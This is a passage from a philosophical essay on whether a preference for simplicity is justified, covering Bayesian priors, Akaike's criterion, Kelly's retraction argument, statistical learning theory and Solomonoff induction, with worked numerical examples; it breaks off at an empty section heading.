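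In 1959 Popper objected that such a ranking breaks the axioms of probability. A straight line is a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², in which c is 0. Every law in the family of lines is therefore also in the family of parabolas, so the true law must be at least as likely to be in the second family as in the first. Jeffreys's prior makes it half as likely. The simpler hypothesis here claims more than its rival because it rules out every curve that bends, whereas the simpler theory in the unicorn example claimed less.

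Popper concluded that scientists should try lines first because lines are *less* probable and easier to refute. This is a methodological reason, and it also applies to hypotheses that nobody thinks scientists should try first. For example, the hypothesis that all emeralds are green until eleven tonight and then turn blue is also easy to refute.

The usual reply to Popper is to compare hypotheses that do not overlap. If we require c to be nonzero in a parabola, no line is a parabola, and the probability axioms allow lines to have the higher prior. The problem does not arise for single functions that disagree somewhere. On the numbers 0 to 18, f(x) = x and the cubic that fits the same three observations give different values at input 0, so either could be more probable.

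The reply makes Jeffreys's ranking consistent but gives no reason to adopt it, since the axioms also allow the opposite ranking. Someone who spreads their probability smoothly over all values of a, b and c gives zero probability to a line, which requires c to be exactly 0, and no amount of data will raise it. To treat lines as possible, they have to assign lines some probability in advance.

Chen (2022), in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, allows the hypotheses to overlap and changes the claim. On his principle, simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, which is not the same as being more likely to be true. Einstein's equation for general relativity (GR) permits a certain set of possible universes. Suppose we add a few random universes that violate the equation, and call the hypothesis that ours is somewhere in the enlarged set GR⁺. GR⁺ is true whenever GR is, so it cannot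 be less probable. But a law has to be more than true, and a patchwork like GR⁺ is a poor candidate. Chen can therefore say, without contradiction, that

P(GR⁺ is a law) < P(GR is a law) ≤ P(GR is true) ≤ P(GR⁺ is true).

Chen's case for the principle rests on rival theories that fit all the evidence anyone will ever collect. In the standard theory of electromagnetism, the world contains charged particles and an electromagnetic field. A rival theory removes the field and adds a very complicated law that lists the value the field would have had at every place and time. Under this law, the particles move as if the field were there. Experiments can't distinguish the two theories, and it is hard to see what local facts could favour one over the other. Yet physicists seem justified in believing the standard theory, and the main difference is that its laws are simpler. Chen concludes that simplicity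 must be a guide to what the laws are.

He also thinks it is a better foundation for induction than the old principle that nature is uniform. Nature is not uniform, since the core of the Sun is very different from the surface of the Earth, but simple laws could hold in both places.

A sceptic can deny this argument's premise that physicists are justified in believing the standard theory, rather than merely finding it convenient. Chen reports an objection from the philosopher John Roberts, who finds it extravagant to claim such knowledge of how the world happens to be without any evidence from experience, and thinks that even Kant would not have gone so far. Chen accepts that justification has to end somewhere. He writes in *Laws of Physics* (2023) that the principle "is not justified by anything else", and compares it to trusting our senses, which we also do without proof. He also accepts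 that the principle is vague, because no single measure of simplicity suits every law. The vagueness matters little when one theory is vastly more complicated than the other by any reasonable measure, as in his examples, but the principle gives little guidance in closer cases.

### Why a flexible hypothesis can lose

Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and update them by Bayes' theorem. Some hope to avoid using a prior that favours simpler hypotheses. They point out that the theorem can favour the simpler of two hypotheses even when both start with the same probability.

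Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets five heads, in some particular order. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The other is that it has an unknown bias, with every chance of heads θ between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. If the coin is fair, every sequence of ten tosses has probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024. If the bias is unknown, we have to average over θ. A sequence with h heads and t tails has probability θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ for a given θ, and the average is

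∫₀¹ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dθ = h! t! / (h + t + 1)!

where h! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to h. For five heads and five tails this comes to 1/2772. The sequence is therefore 2.7 times as probable if the coin is fair, and if the two hypotheses started level, the fair coin now has a probability of 73%. With nine heads and one tail the average is 1/110. That is 9.3 times as high as 1/1024, so the unknown bias rises to 90%.

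The fair coin does better in the first comparison because the probabilities of all 1024 sequences must add up to 1 under each hypothesis. An unknown bias makes every number of heads from 0 to 10 equally probable, at 1/11 each. The 1/11 for five heads is divided among 252 sequences, while the 1/11 for nine heads is divided among only ten. The unknown-bias hypothesis gives much of its probability to lopsided results, which leaves less for balanced ones.

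The unknown-bias hypothesis includes the setting θ = 1/2, which fits five heads exactly as well as the fair coin does. It still gives the sequence a lower probability than the fair coin does, because it averages over all settings of θ, and most of the others fit worse. Averaging lowers the probability it gives a sequence even when it does better than the fair coin. For nine heads, the best setting, θ = 0.9, gives the sequence a probability of about 1/26, well above the average of 1/110.

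Evidence for the simple hypothesis also builds up slowly. Getting 50 heads in a hundred tosses favours the fair coin by a factor of only 8, while getting 90 heads would favour the unknown bias by a factor of several hundred trillion.

The size of the fair coin's advantage depends on the prior for θ. If the unknown bias could only lie between 0.4 and 0.6, again with all values equally likely, the sequence with five heads would have an average probability of about 1/1,090, and the fair coin's advantage would almost disappear.

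The philosopher Kevin Kelly has objected that giving the two hypotheses equal prior probabilities is also less neutral than it looks. Suppose θ can take only the 101 values 0%, 1%, 2% up to 100%. If the fair-coin hypothesis gets half of the prior probability and the unknown bias gets the other half, each value within the unknown bias gets only about half a percent. The prior therefore favours a fair coin over a coin with a 60% chance of heads by about a hundred to one. If all 101 values are equally probable at the start instead, five heads in ten tosses raise the probability that the coin is fair from about 1% to only 2.7%.

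Real coins are nearly symmetrical, and people have tossed a great many of them, so we have a good local reason, of the kind Sober asks for, to single out 50%. We may have no such reason for an unfamiliar process.

The three observations on the numbers 0 to 18 show that the theorem rewards simplicity in the sense of a class having few members. If all the polynomials within a class are equally probable, the straight lines give the three observed answers a probability of 1/361, because one of the 361 lines fits. The polynomials up to cubics give them a probability of 19/130,321, or 1/6859. The observations therefore favour the straight lines over the polynomials up to cubics by a factor of 19. But the class x³ − 4x² + ax + b does as well as the straight lines, because it also has 361 members, one of which fits.

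So the theorem penalises only the flexibility of a class of hypotheses. As single hypotheses, f(x) = x and the cubic each give the observed answers a probability of 1, so the observations don't change the ratio of their probabilities. Anyone who ends up thinking f(x) = x is more probable must have given it a higher prior, perhaps because it has a shorter program, as in Solomonoff induction.

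## Does preferring simplicity help even if the world is complex?

Someone who thinks most truths are complicated may still have reason to try simple hypotheses first, if doing so improves their predictions or gets them to the truth more easily. These arguments for preferring simplicity don't use a prior that favours simple hypotheses, so they might avoid the question of where such a prior comes from.

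### Extra parameters fit noise

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Hirotugu Akaike's 1973 statistical theorem to explain why simpler theories tend to predict better. A fitted curve usually matches the data we used to choose it better than it matches new data, and Akaike estimated the size of the difference.

Suppose we measure a quantity y at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and get 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9. Each measurement contains random noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For each degree of polynomial, we choose the curve with the smallest total squared error. The best line is y = 2.1x − 1.3, with a total squared error of 1.9. The best quartic, which has five parameters, passes through all five points, so its total is 0.

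The quartic fits so well because each extra parameter lets the curve bend towards the errors in these particular measurements, and new measurements will have different errors. Suppose we measure a constant quantity five times, with independent noise of variance 1. The true value has an expected total squared error of 5, both on these measurements and on five new ones. If we instead estimate the quantity with one parameter, the average of our measurements, the expected total is 4 on the old measurements and 6 on the new ones, because the average shifts towards the old errors. Each further parameter in a polynomial likewise lowers the expected total by 1 on the old data and raises it by 1 on new data, apart from the effect of any real pattern it captures.

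Akaike's criterion corrects for this with a penalty. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, writes the score of a family T with k parameters on evidence E as

AIC(T) = log P(E | T̂) − k,

where T̂ is the member of T that makes E most probable. In our example, the first term is minus half the total squared error, plus a constant that is the same for every family. Without that constant, the scores are:

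| Family | Parameters | Total squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 46 | −24.00 |
| Line | 2 | 1.90 | −2.95 |
| Parabola | 3 | 1.83 | −3.91 |
| Cubic | 4 | 1.43 | −4.71 |
| Quartic | 5 | 0 | −5.00 |

The line has the highest score. The constant is simpler still, but it fits too badly for its smaller penalty to matter.

A line can predict better than a parabola even when the true curve is a parabola. Suppose the true coefficient of x² is 0.2. If we fit a line to five measurements and test it on five new ones at the same values of x, its expected total squared error is 7.56, compared with 8 for a fitted parabola. Ignoring the slight bend adds 0.56 to the error, whereas estimating it from five noisy points adds 1. With ten measurements at each value of x, ignoring the bend adds 5.6 and estimating it still adds only 1, so the parabola predicts better. How simple a curve we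 should use therefore depends on how much data we have as well as on the true curve.

The theorem does need other assumptions. In general it is an approximation, which requires enough data that the parameter estimates would follow a bell curve over repeated samples. It also requires new data to come from the same source as the old, so it doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction. In our example, it applies only to new measurements at the same values of x, so it gives no reason to trust either the line's prediction of 11.3 at x = 6 or the quartic's prediction of −9.

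Kelly objects that predicting well is different from finding the true theory. A scientist with five measurements would predict better with a line even if she knew for certain that the true curve was the parabola with the slight bend, but didn't know its exact coefficients. We also use theories to predict the effects of intervening in a system, which requires getting its causes right. A model can closely match the observed frequencies and still get the causes wrong.

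More data doesn't close this gap either. If the true curve is a line, a parabola gets a higher score whenever its extra parameter reduces the total squared error by more than 2. Noise alone produces a reduction that large about 16% of the time, however large the sample. Forster and Sober's claim was about predictive accuracy, so Kelly's objection limits what their argument can support but doesn't refute it.

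The argument also depends on the data being noisy. The three observations on the numbers 0 to 18 contain no noise, so Akaike's theorem gives us no reason to prefer f(x) = x to the cubic.

Forster and Sober themselves raised a further problem. We can put the quartic that passes through our five points in a family of its own. This family has no adjustable parameters and no errors, so it scores 0 and beats the line. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (2022) argues that the problem arises because balancing fit against simplicity works only among models that we have some reason, independent of the current data, to consider. That seems right, and it excludes the one-member family, which we built from the data. But then we have to decide which families are worth considering before Akaike's theorem can help.

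### The fewest changes of mind

Kelly himself defends Occam's razor as a way to find the true theory. He doesn't think simplicity can indicate which theory is true, since the razor leads to the same choice however complex the truth is. He also thinks it isn't enough that a learner who prefers simple theories will eventually reach the truth, because learners with many other biases will too. He looks for a justification between these two, and compares the razor to directions a local resident gives lost drivers. She sends them all to the same highway entrance without knowing where they live, and those who ignore her may have to turn round and come back.

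His main example is a machine that emits particles at irregular intervals. A scientist has to say how many it will emit in total, knowing that the number is finite but not when the last particle will come. A scientist who follows Occam's razor never gives a number higher than the count so far.

Suppose two particles have appeared. The Occam scientist answers that there are two in total, while a colleague who hopes to avoid a later retraction answers three. No new particle appears for a long time. If there are only two and she never gives up "three", she will never reach the truth, so any method that guarantees reaching it must eventually take her back to "two". If a third particle appears after she switches, both scientists have to move to "three", and she has changed her mind twice while he has changed his once. Each further particle can force both of them to change again, so she can't count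 on making up the difference.

She could have been lucky. If the third particle had appeared at once, she would have had no changes of mind to make and he would have had one. But Kelly compares worst cases and counts only changes from the present onwards, so a scientist who avoided a change of mind by missing an earlier particle can't use that to excuse a reckless guess later.

The particles could also be terms in a polynomial. If the coefficient of x² is tiny, only a large sample will reveal it, and no finite sample can rule out a coefficient too small for that sample to detect. A scientist who starts with a line and adds terms as the data require them changes theory at most once for each new term. One who starts with a cubic may have to go back to a line and then add the terms again.

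Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, explains how the argument applies to emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or those examined before some date are green and those examined from then on are blue. If we assume that all are green until a blue one turns up, and then conclude that the switch happened on that date, we change our minds at most once. If we start by predicting a switch in 2050, we may have to change our minds twice, first when emeralds stay green in 2050 and again if blue ones appear later. Translating everything into "grue" and "bleen" doesn't alter these counts.

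However, they do depend on which possibilities we allow. Let 2050 be the date in the definition of "grue", and suppose that either all emeralds are grue, or they are grue up to some date and bleen from then on. These possibilities include "all emeralds are green", which is a switch from grue to bleen in 2050. Someone who starts with "all emeralds are grue" now needs at most one change of mind, while someone who starts with "all emeralds are green" may need two. Kelly takes the question and its possible answers as given, so we can use his argument to decide where to start, but not to show that the ordinary list of possibilities is the right one.

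Fitzpatrick's main objection is that the argument gives us no reason to trust what the chosen theory predicts now. After seeing two particles, the Occam scientist answers "two", but he has no reason to think a third is unlikely to appear in the next hour. Fitzpatrick considers a rival to accepted aerodynamics that fits all the evidence so far but predicts that planes engineers judge safe will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Kelly can reply that adopting the rival risks an extra change of theory, but that gives passengers no reason to expect their plane to stay up. Wesley Salmon had similarly complained that Popper's account of science gave no grounds for relying on a theory's predictions.

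Kelly could reply that nobody has solved the problem of induction, so we should settle for efficiency. Fitzpatrick agrees that nobody has solved it, but thinks prediction is so central to science that an account that leaves it out is inadequate. Another reply is that scientists could adopt degrees of belief because these help them converge efficiently, and then use them as a measure of confidence. But choosing degrees of belief for their long-run effects gives no reason to expect tomorrow's predictions to come true.

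I think Fitzpatrick is right about this. Kelly still gives scientists a good reason to add complications only when the data require them, provided they can wait and revise. Kelly's argument doesn't apply to theories that agree on all possible data, such as Chen's two versions of electromagnetism, because no method is guaranteed to find the true one.

### Guarantees from statistical learning theory

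Statistical learning theory does concern predictions about the next case. Sterkenburg illustrates it with a system that counts seabass in a river by classifying underwater pictures. Each picture has two recorded features, the size of the main object and the brightness, and people label a sample of pictures "seabass" or "not seabass". The theory's central assumption is that the labelled pictures and all later ones are independent draws from the same unknown distribution D.

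Each hypothesis h then has a true risk L_D(h), which is the probability that it misclassifies a new picture, and an empirical error L_S(h), which is the proportion of the sample S that it misclassifies. If we fix a hypothesis before seeing the sample, its empirical error converges to its true risk as the sample grows, by the law of large numbers. But a learner chooses its hypothesis after seeing the sample, and it tends to choose one with a low empirical error. If a thousand hypotheses each label ten pictures at random, there is a 62% chance that at least one labels all ten correctly.

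The learner therefore needs the two numbers to be close for every hypothesis in its class at once. A class H has the uniform convergence property if, for any margin ε and any failure probability δ, there is a sample size beyond which, whatever D is,

P(|L_D(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H) ≥ 1 − δ.

For a class of N hypotheses and a sample of m pictures, standard bounds give this with

ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2m).

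With 1,000 pictures and a 5% chance of failure, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for a single hypothesis and 9.4 points for a million. If the class contains a separate hypothesis for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the pictures, the margin is 59 points, which is too wide to be useful. For infinite classes, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that uniform convergence holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite. A lower dimension gives a better guarantee.

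Uniform convergence justifies empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the hypothesis in the class with the fewest errors on the sample. The chosen hypothesis has a true risk at most ε above its empirical error. Its empirical error is no higher than that of the hypothesis with the lowest true risk, which is at most ε above that lowest risk. So the chosen hypothesis has a true risk at most 2ε above the lowest in the class. With a million hypotheses and 1,000 pictures, 2ε is about 19 percentage points, and with 100,000 pictures it is about 2.

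But the best hypothesis available may be bad. We can split the true risk of the chosen hypothesis ĥ into two parts:

L_D(ĥ) = min L_D(h) + [L_D(ĥ) − min L_D(h)],

where the minimum is over all h in H. The first part is the approximation error, the risk of the best hypothesis in the class. The second is the estimation error, the extra risk from failing to find it. Overfitting increases the second part, and the theorem limits only that part.

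Suppose small, medium and large objects each appear in a third of the pictures, and only the medium ones are seabass. If every hypothesis has the form "seabass if larger than c", the best choice of c misclassifies a third of the pictures. More data will bring the learner closer to that error rate but not below it. Uniform convergence means the error on the sample will also be about a third, so the failure is at least visible. A class with two cut-offs, one for the smallest seabass and one for the largest, contains a perfect hypothesis. This class is slightly more complex, so its guarantee against overfitting is slightly weaker.

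Structural risk minimisation automates part of this choice. The learner starts with a sequence of classes H₁, H₂ and so on, and gives each a weight w(n), with the weights adding up to at most 1. It then chooses the hypothesis that minimises

L_S(h) + εₙ(m, w(n)δ),

where n is the class that h belongs to (or, if it belongs to several, the one with the smallest penalty). The second term is the margin for that class, and it is larger for classes with higher capacity or lower weight. Suppose three equally weighted classes contain a hundred, ten thousand and a trillion hypotheses, and their best members misclassify 20%, 11% and 10% of 1,000 pictures. With a 5% chance of failure, the penalties are 6.9, 8.4 and 12.7 points. The totals are 26.9, 19.4 and 22.7, so the learner chooses from the middle class.

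Sterkenburg uses these results to make what he calls a means-ends argument for simplicity. A learner can have the guarantees only if it uses a simple class, and the guarantees are worth having, so the learner should keep the class as simple as it reasonably can. The argument does not assume that simple classes are more likely to contain the truth.

He is careful about the qualification "as it reasonably can". The simplest possible class contains only one hypothesis, so the guarantee is excellent but the learner can't learn anything. We need to use what we already know about fish and cameras to avoid simplifying too far. If we know too little to rule out most hypotheses, a class that reflects our knowledge may be too large for the guarantee to be useful. Structural risk minimisation eases this problem by using the data to help choose the class, but somebody still has to choose the sequence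 of classes and the weights.

The guarantee also describes the method before the sample is drawn. A method that succeeds on 95% of samples can still fail on the one drawn, and Sterkenburg warns against reading the 95% as the probability that the chosen hypothesis is good. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the camera moves to a different river, where the pictures may come from a different distribution. A low-capacity class is necessary for the guarantee but not for success, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* notes in discussing neural networks that predict well without one.

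### Do short descriptions predict better?

In 1987 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published a theorem that seems to defend a preference for single hypotheses with short descriptions. It belongs to probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which studies when a learner will probably find a hypothesis with a low error rate. Roughly, if a learner always finds a hypothesis that fits its data and is much shorter than the data, that hypothesis will probably predict well given enough data.

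A simplified version of the proof starts with a hypothesis that is wrong about more than 10% of cases. The chance that it fits 200 independent examples perfectly is below 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in ten billion. At most about two million hypotheses have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so the chance that any of them is wrong about more than 10% of cases and still fits all 200 examples is below 0.15%. A learner that finds a description of 20 bits or fewer that fits all the examples has therefore probably found a hypothesis that is right at least 90% of the time.

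Pearl's remark about his own results applies here too, since any other two million hypotheses would give the same guarantee if we chose them before seeing the data. Herrmann makes this criticism precise in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* by proving a parallel theorem for a learner that selects from small classes of complex hypotheses. Kelly makes the same point about a learner that prefers verbose rules.

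This means the theorem doesn't show that short hypotheses are special. It does give a reason to commit to a small set of hypotheses before seeing the data, because a learner that draws up its list afterwards can always include something that fits. Fixing a language in advance is one way to make that commitment. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that any hypothesis in the set will fit. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos complained in 1999 that such results apply only if, "by good fortune", one of the chosen hypotheses agrees with the data, and that they give no guidance on how to choose the set.

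### Guarantees relative to a class

Domingos also cited the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that for every problem where a simpler hypothesis does better, there is another where it does worse. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply to this kind of pessimism that the theorems concern methods whose only input is data. Empirical risk minimisation also needs a class of hypotheses as input, and it becomes a data-only method only once we fix that class. The general procedure is guaranteed, for every class of finite VC dimension, to have a good chance of coming close to the best hypothesis in the class. This doesn't conflict with the theorems, because the best hypothesis in the class may still be poor.

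Some learning procedures have no such guarantee. For example, one that picks the hypothesis with the most errors on the sample does badly relative to almost any useful class. So despite the no-free-lunch theorems, some procedures are more reasonable than others for someone who has already chosen a class.

Sterkenburg connects this with a philosophical tradition that goes back to the American pragmatist Charles Peirce. On this view, inquiry starts from beliefs we don't actually doubt, and writing down a sceptical question isn't enough to make us doubt them. The task is then to improve our beliefs, and guarantees relative to a class can help. This view fits the fish counter fairly well, since its designers know a good deal about seabass before they collect any pictures.

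Preferring simplicity helps a reasoner less if they have no such beliefs. On the numbers 0 to 18, a learner gets the same guarantee against overfitting from the straight lines as from the rival class of cubics.

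## Preferring short programs: Solomonoff induction

The guarantees of statistical learning theory depend on a class of hypotheses that somebody has to choose. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that seems to avoid this choice. It covers every pattern that a computer program can produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. According to a standard textbook that Sterkenburg quotes, this "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction.

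### A weighted mixture of predictors

The task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time. This covers many kinds of prediction, because computers can store any data as bits. A predictor takes the bits so far and gives a probability to each possible next bit. We can score each prediction by its log loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability given to the bit that came next. The loss is 0 bits when p is 1, 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 2 bits when p is 1/4. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so their logarithms add, and the total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ μ(x), where μ(x) is the probability the predictor gives to the whole sequence.

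Suppose we have a list of predictors μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and give each a positive weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The mixture of these predictors gives the sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

and its probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

For example, suppose a mixture contains three predictors with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The first gives every bit a probability of 1/2, the second always gives 0 a probability of 90%, and the third gives a probability of 90% to each bit of an alternating sequence that starts with 0. After the sequence 0101, the third predictor's weight has risen from 25% to 83%, and the mixture gives a probability of 84% to the next bit being 0. The mixture's total loss so far is 2.34 bits, which is 1.73 bits more than the loss of the best predictor, the third, at 0.61 bits.

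That difference can never exceed 2 bits, however long the sequence becomes. None of the terms in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for every predictor i. Therefore

−log₂ ξ(x) − (−log₂ μᵢ(x)) = log₂ (μᵢ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂ (1/wᵢ) = −log₂ wᵢ.

The left side is the mixture's regret, meaning its extra loss compared with predictor i. The bound holds for every sequence, however it was generated.

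Solomonoff's mixture includes every program that makes predictions, and an n-bit program has a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. If we write programs so that none is the beginning of another, this weight is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, so the weights add up to at most 1.

A 20-bit program has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits more than that program over the whole sequence. On a sequence of a million bits, that is an average of at most 0.00002 extra bits per prediction. If the program predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, the mixture's total loss is at most 20 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so someone who always guesses the bit with the higher probability will be wrong at most 20 times.

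The weights also distinguish between the functions on the numbers 0 to 18. If the shortest program for f(x) = x is 10 bits shorter than the shortest program for the cubic, it starts with 1,024 times the weight of the cubic's program. Both programs fit the three observations, so the ratio stays the same and the mixture strongly favours 0 as the answer for input 0.

### Why no computer can run it

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam held that any such method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

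In Sterkenburg's simplified version, we take any computable predictor and build a sequence against it. At each step we calculate the predictor's probabilities and write down whichever bit it assigns the lower probability, or either bit if there is a tie. The predictor therefore loses at least one bit at every step, however long the sequence runs. But the sequence is computable, and a program that contains a copy of the predictor and follows the same rule gets every bit right.

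For example, a predictor might estimate the chance of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2), which is what the unknown-bias hypothesis about the coin implies. If we always write the bit it considers less likely, and write 0 when there is a tie, we get 010101…, a simple pattern that defeats it. We can add a predictor for alternating bits, but the result is still computable, so some other sequence will defeat it.

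Solomonoff's mixture learns every computable sequence, so it can't be computable. The first difficulty is that no program can list exactly those programs that keep making predictions for ever. Some programs stop producing output partway through, and because of the halting problem, no general procedure can identify them all in advance.

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made Solomonoff's proposal rigorous around 1970 by including programs that might stall, whose probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. A computer can list all these programs, run them in parallel and raise its estimate of ξ(x) whenever another one outputs x. The estimate never falls, and it approaches the true value. The mixture also belongs to the class it mixes, so it seems to meet a weakened version of both of Putnam's conditions.

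But a prediction is the ratio ξ(x1)/ξ(x). We can approach the numerator and the denominator from below, but the ratio may rise or fall as we do, and we can't tell how far it still has to move. Sterkenburg proves that this problem is unavoidable. Suppose we could approach the predictions from below. We could then write 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed 1/2, which must eventually happen because the mixture learns the sequence 1111…. Then we write a 0 and repeat the process. The resulting sequence is computable and contains infinitely many 0s, but the mixture gives each of them a probability below 1/2. This contradicts the fact that the mixture learns every computable sequence.

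We can only have a procedure whose estimates eventually settle down, without any sign that they have. If we widen the class again to admit every such predictor, Putnam's original argument applies to the wider class. In practice, somebody has to stop the calculation and use the current estimate. Nobody can carry out the procedure unless a computable rule decides when to stop, but such a rule makes the whole procedure computable, and then some simple variation on it will defeat it.

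Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal for unlimited computing power. They doubt that the sequences that defeat the ideal would arise naturally, because computing one means waiting for extremely slow programs to finish. The longest-running five-state Turing machine that eventually halts takes 47,176,870 steps, and this maximum grows faster than any computable function of the number of states. This is a reasonable defence of the ideal, but not of the approximations people can actually run, because the sequence that defeats a computable predictor takes about as long to compute as the predictor's own predictions.

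They also point out that the regret bound depends on log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. If we instead require a definite guess each time and count mistakes, some sequence makes the ideal predictor wrong every time. On that same sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time, because at least half the bits are 0s or at least half are 1s.

### Does the guarantee depend on brevity?

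The regret bound requires only that every predictor has a positive weight. We could give half the total weight to a program a million bits long and divide the rest among the other programs in any way that leaves each a positive weight, and the mixture would still have a fixed limit on its regret against each predictor. Sterkenburg calls this property dominance. He argues that the mixture is reliable on all computable patterns because of dominance, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

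A theorem about the Solomonoff-Levin mixtures supports him. It shows that any computable set of positive weights for Levin's wider class of programs gives the same mixture as weighting programs by their length on some universal computer. A preference for short programs is therefore one of several ways to describe the prior. In the abstract of an earlier paper, quoted in the LessWrong forum post *New Philosophical Work on Solomonoff Induction*, he concludes that Solomonoff prediction relies on an assumption of "effectiveness", roughly that the pattern is computable.

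A commenter on that post offers a different defence of simplicity. There are infinitely many hypotheses, and their probabilities must add up to 1. If p(n) is the total probability of all hypotheses with complexity n, then p(n) must shrink towards zero as n grows. Any prior must therefore give low probability to almost all very complex hypotheses. This is correct but, as the commenter notes, only describes the limit. A particular complex hypothesis can still have a high probability, so the argument doesn't justify ranking f(x) = x above the cubic.

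Shorter programs place a tighter limit on the mixture's regret, which is at most 20 bits relative to a 20-bit program but can reach a million relative to a million-bit program. This difference matters a great deal when data are finite. But the choice of computer determines which programs are short, and the invariance theorem limits the difference in program length between computers only to within a constant that may be large. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), call this choice a big open question and add that "no answer is in sight". Two versions of the prior based on different computers will eventually agree in their predictions if the data come from a computable probability distribution. However, Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

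He also cites a dilemma that Sven Neth posed in 2023 for people who answer the two standard complaints separately. They say the choice of computer doesn't matter because the predictions converge, and incomputability doesn't matter because we can use approximations. But two computable approximations need not converge, so the second answer undermines the first.

The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction may even give no guidance, because for any computable learning method, we can design a universal computer and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation. Sterkenburg concludes that the theory's practical advice amounts to considering as many hypotheses as possible, and that researchers would do better to examine the biases of the methods they use.

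### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity has no meaning until we choose a language. They propose that a learner should favour predictors that are accessible from what it already has, which they call its information vantage point. A text, for instance, is more accessible the more briefly we can specify it. Someone with no resources needs the whole of *Hamlet* written out, someone with an internet connection needs a one-line command that downloads it, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the title.

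Formally, a universal computer U has access to a store of background information q, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. An n-bit program still gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, but it can now look things up in q. If q contains an interpreter for another programming language, a program can use that language by including only the bits needed to point to the interpreter.

Let M_q(x) be the probability that the new mixture gives to the data x, and let p be the code of some rival predictor. They measure the information that p contains about x, beyond what is in q, by how much the mixture would gain from having p as well:

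I_q(p : x) = log₂ (M_{p,q}(x) / M_q(x)).

Their main theorem is that the mixture's regret against the rival is at most I_q(p : x) plus a constant that depends only on U. This holds because a mixture with access to p can run the rival's code, so it does at least as well as the rival, up to the constant. Its only advantage over the ordinary mixture comes from having p, and I_q(p : x) is the size of that advantage.

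If the data are 1,000 coin tosses and a rival's code contains a copy of the results, the rival predicts perfectly while the mixture loses about 1,000 bits, but the rival's code contains about 1,000 bits of information about the data. If the rival instead uses a million random digits that have nothing to do with the tosses, the older bound would allow a regret of about a million bits because the code is long. The new bound is close to the constant, because the digits contain almost no information about the tosses.

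A second theorem limits how anyone could obtain a better rival. If a program r generates the rival's code from q and some random numbers, the code's expected information about the data is at most the length of r plus a constant. For example, a 20-bit program can't be expected to produce a rival with much more than 20 bits of new information. Ebtekar and colleagues assume that engineers are computable processes, and conclude that nobody can design a predictor that substantially beats the mixture without new information about the data.

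This gives us a reason, which dominance alone doesn't, to prefer short programs. The weights determine which rivals the mixture is guaranteed to predict nearly as well as, and it makes sense to give high weight to rivals we might otherwise have used. On the numbers 0 to 18, we could easily write a program that settles on f(x) = x after seeing only that 4 goes to 4. We couldn't have picked out the cubic until we had seen all three observations, so doing badly against someone who guessed it in advance is no more of a failure than doing badly against someone who already had the answers.

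It also partly answers the complaint about the choice of computer, because the learner's situation now gives a reason for choosing one. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that if q is finite, we can build it into another universal computer, and their method is then ordinary Solomonoff induction on that computer. Some of the arbitrariness remains, because they don't specify U. They want it to be a computer that everyone can agree on, accessible from physics and chosen to keep the constants small, but with only three short observations, even a modest constant could decide the answer.

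The arrangement of the background information also matters. Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel contains every possible book of a certain length, but it is useless because directions to a particular book would be as complicated as the book itself. If somebody had placed *Hamlet* on an altar, the directions to it would be short. A learner's bias therefore depends on what its background information makes easy to find. If that information made the cubic easy to find, the learner would favour the cubic.

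We also have to decide what counts as background and what counts as data. Suppose a learner has seen a long run of 0s. If the run is part of the data, the probability the learner gives to a 1 coming next approaches zero as the run gets longer. If we put the run in the background q and start the prediction afresh, that probability never falls below a fixed positive number, however long the run was. The learner has the same information in both cases, but in the first it is measured against other predictors on the whole sequence, and in the second only on what comes next.

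This reply answers the objection that brevity has no role, and partly answers the one about the choice of computer. It doesn't show that short programs are more likely to be right, and Ebtekar and colleagues don't claim that it does. They write that we can't be sure the mixture will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative is substantially better. The reply also doesn't tell us how to choose among approximations to the mixture. It compares the mixture only with accessible rivals, but the mixture itself is inaccessible because no computer can run it. Sterkenburg's advice to study the biases of actual learning methods therefore still stands, and researchers who ask whether neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction need to say which version they mean.

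### Programs that contain agents

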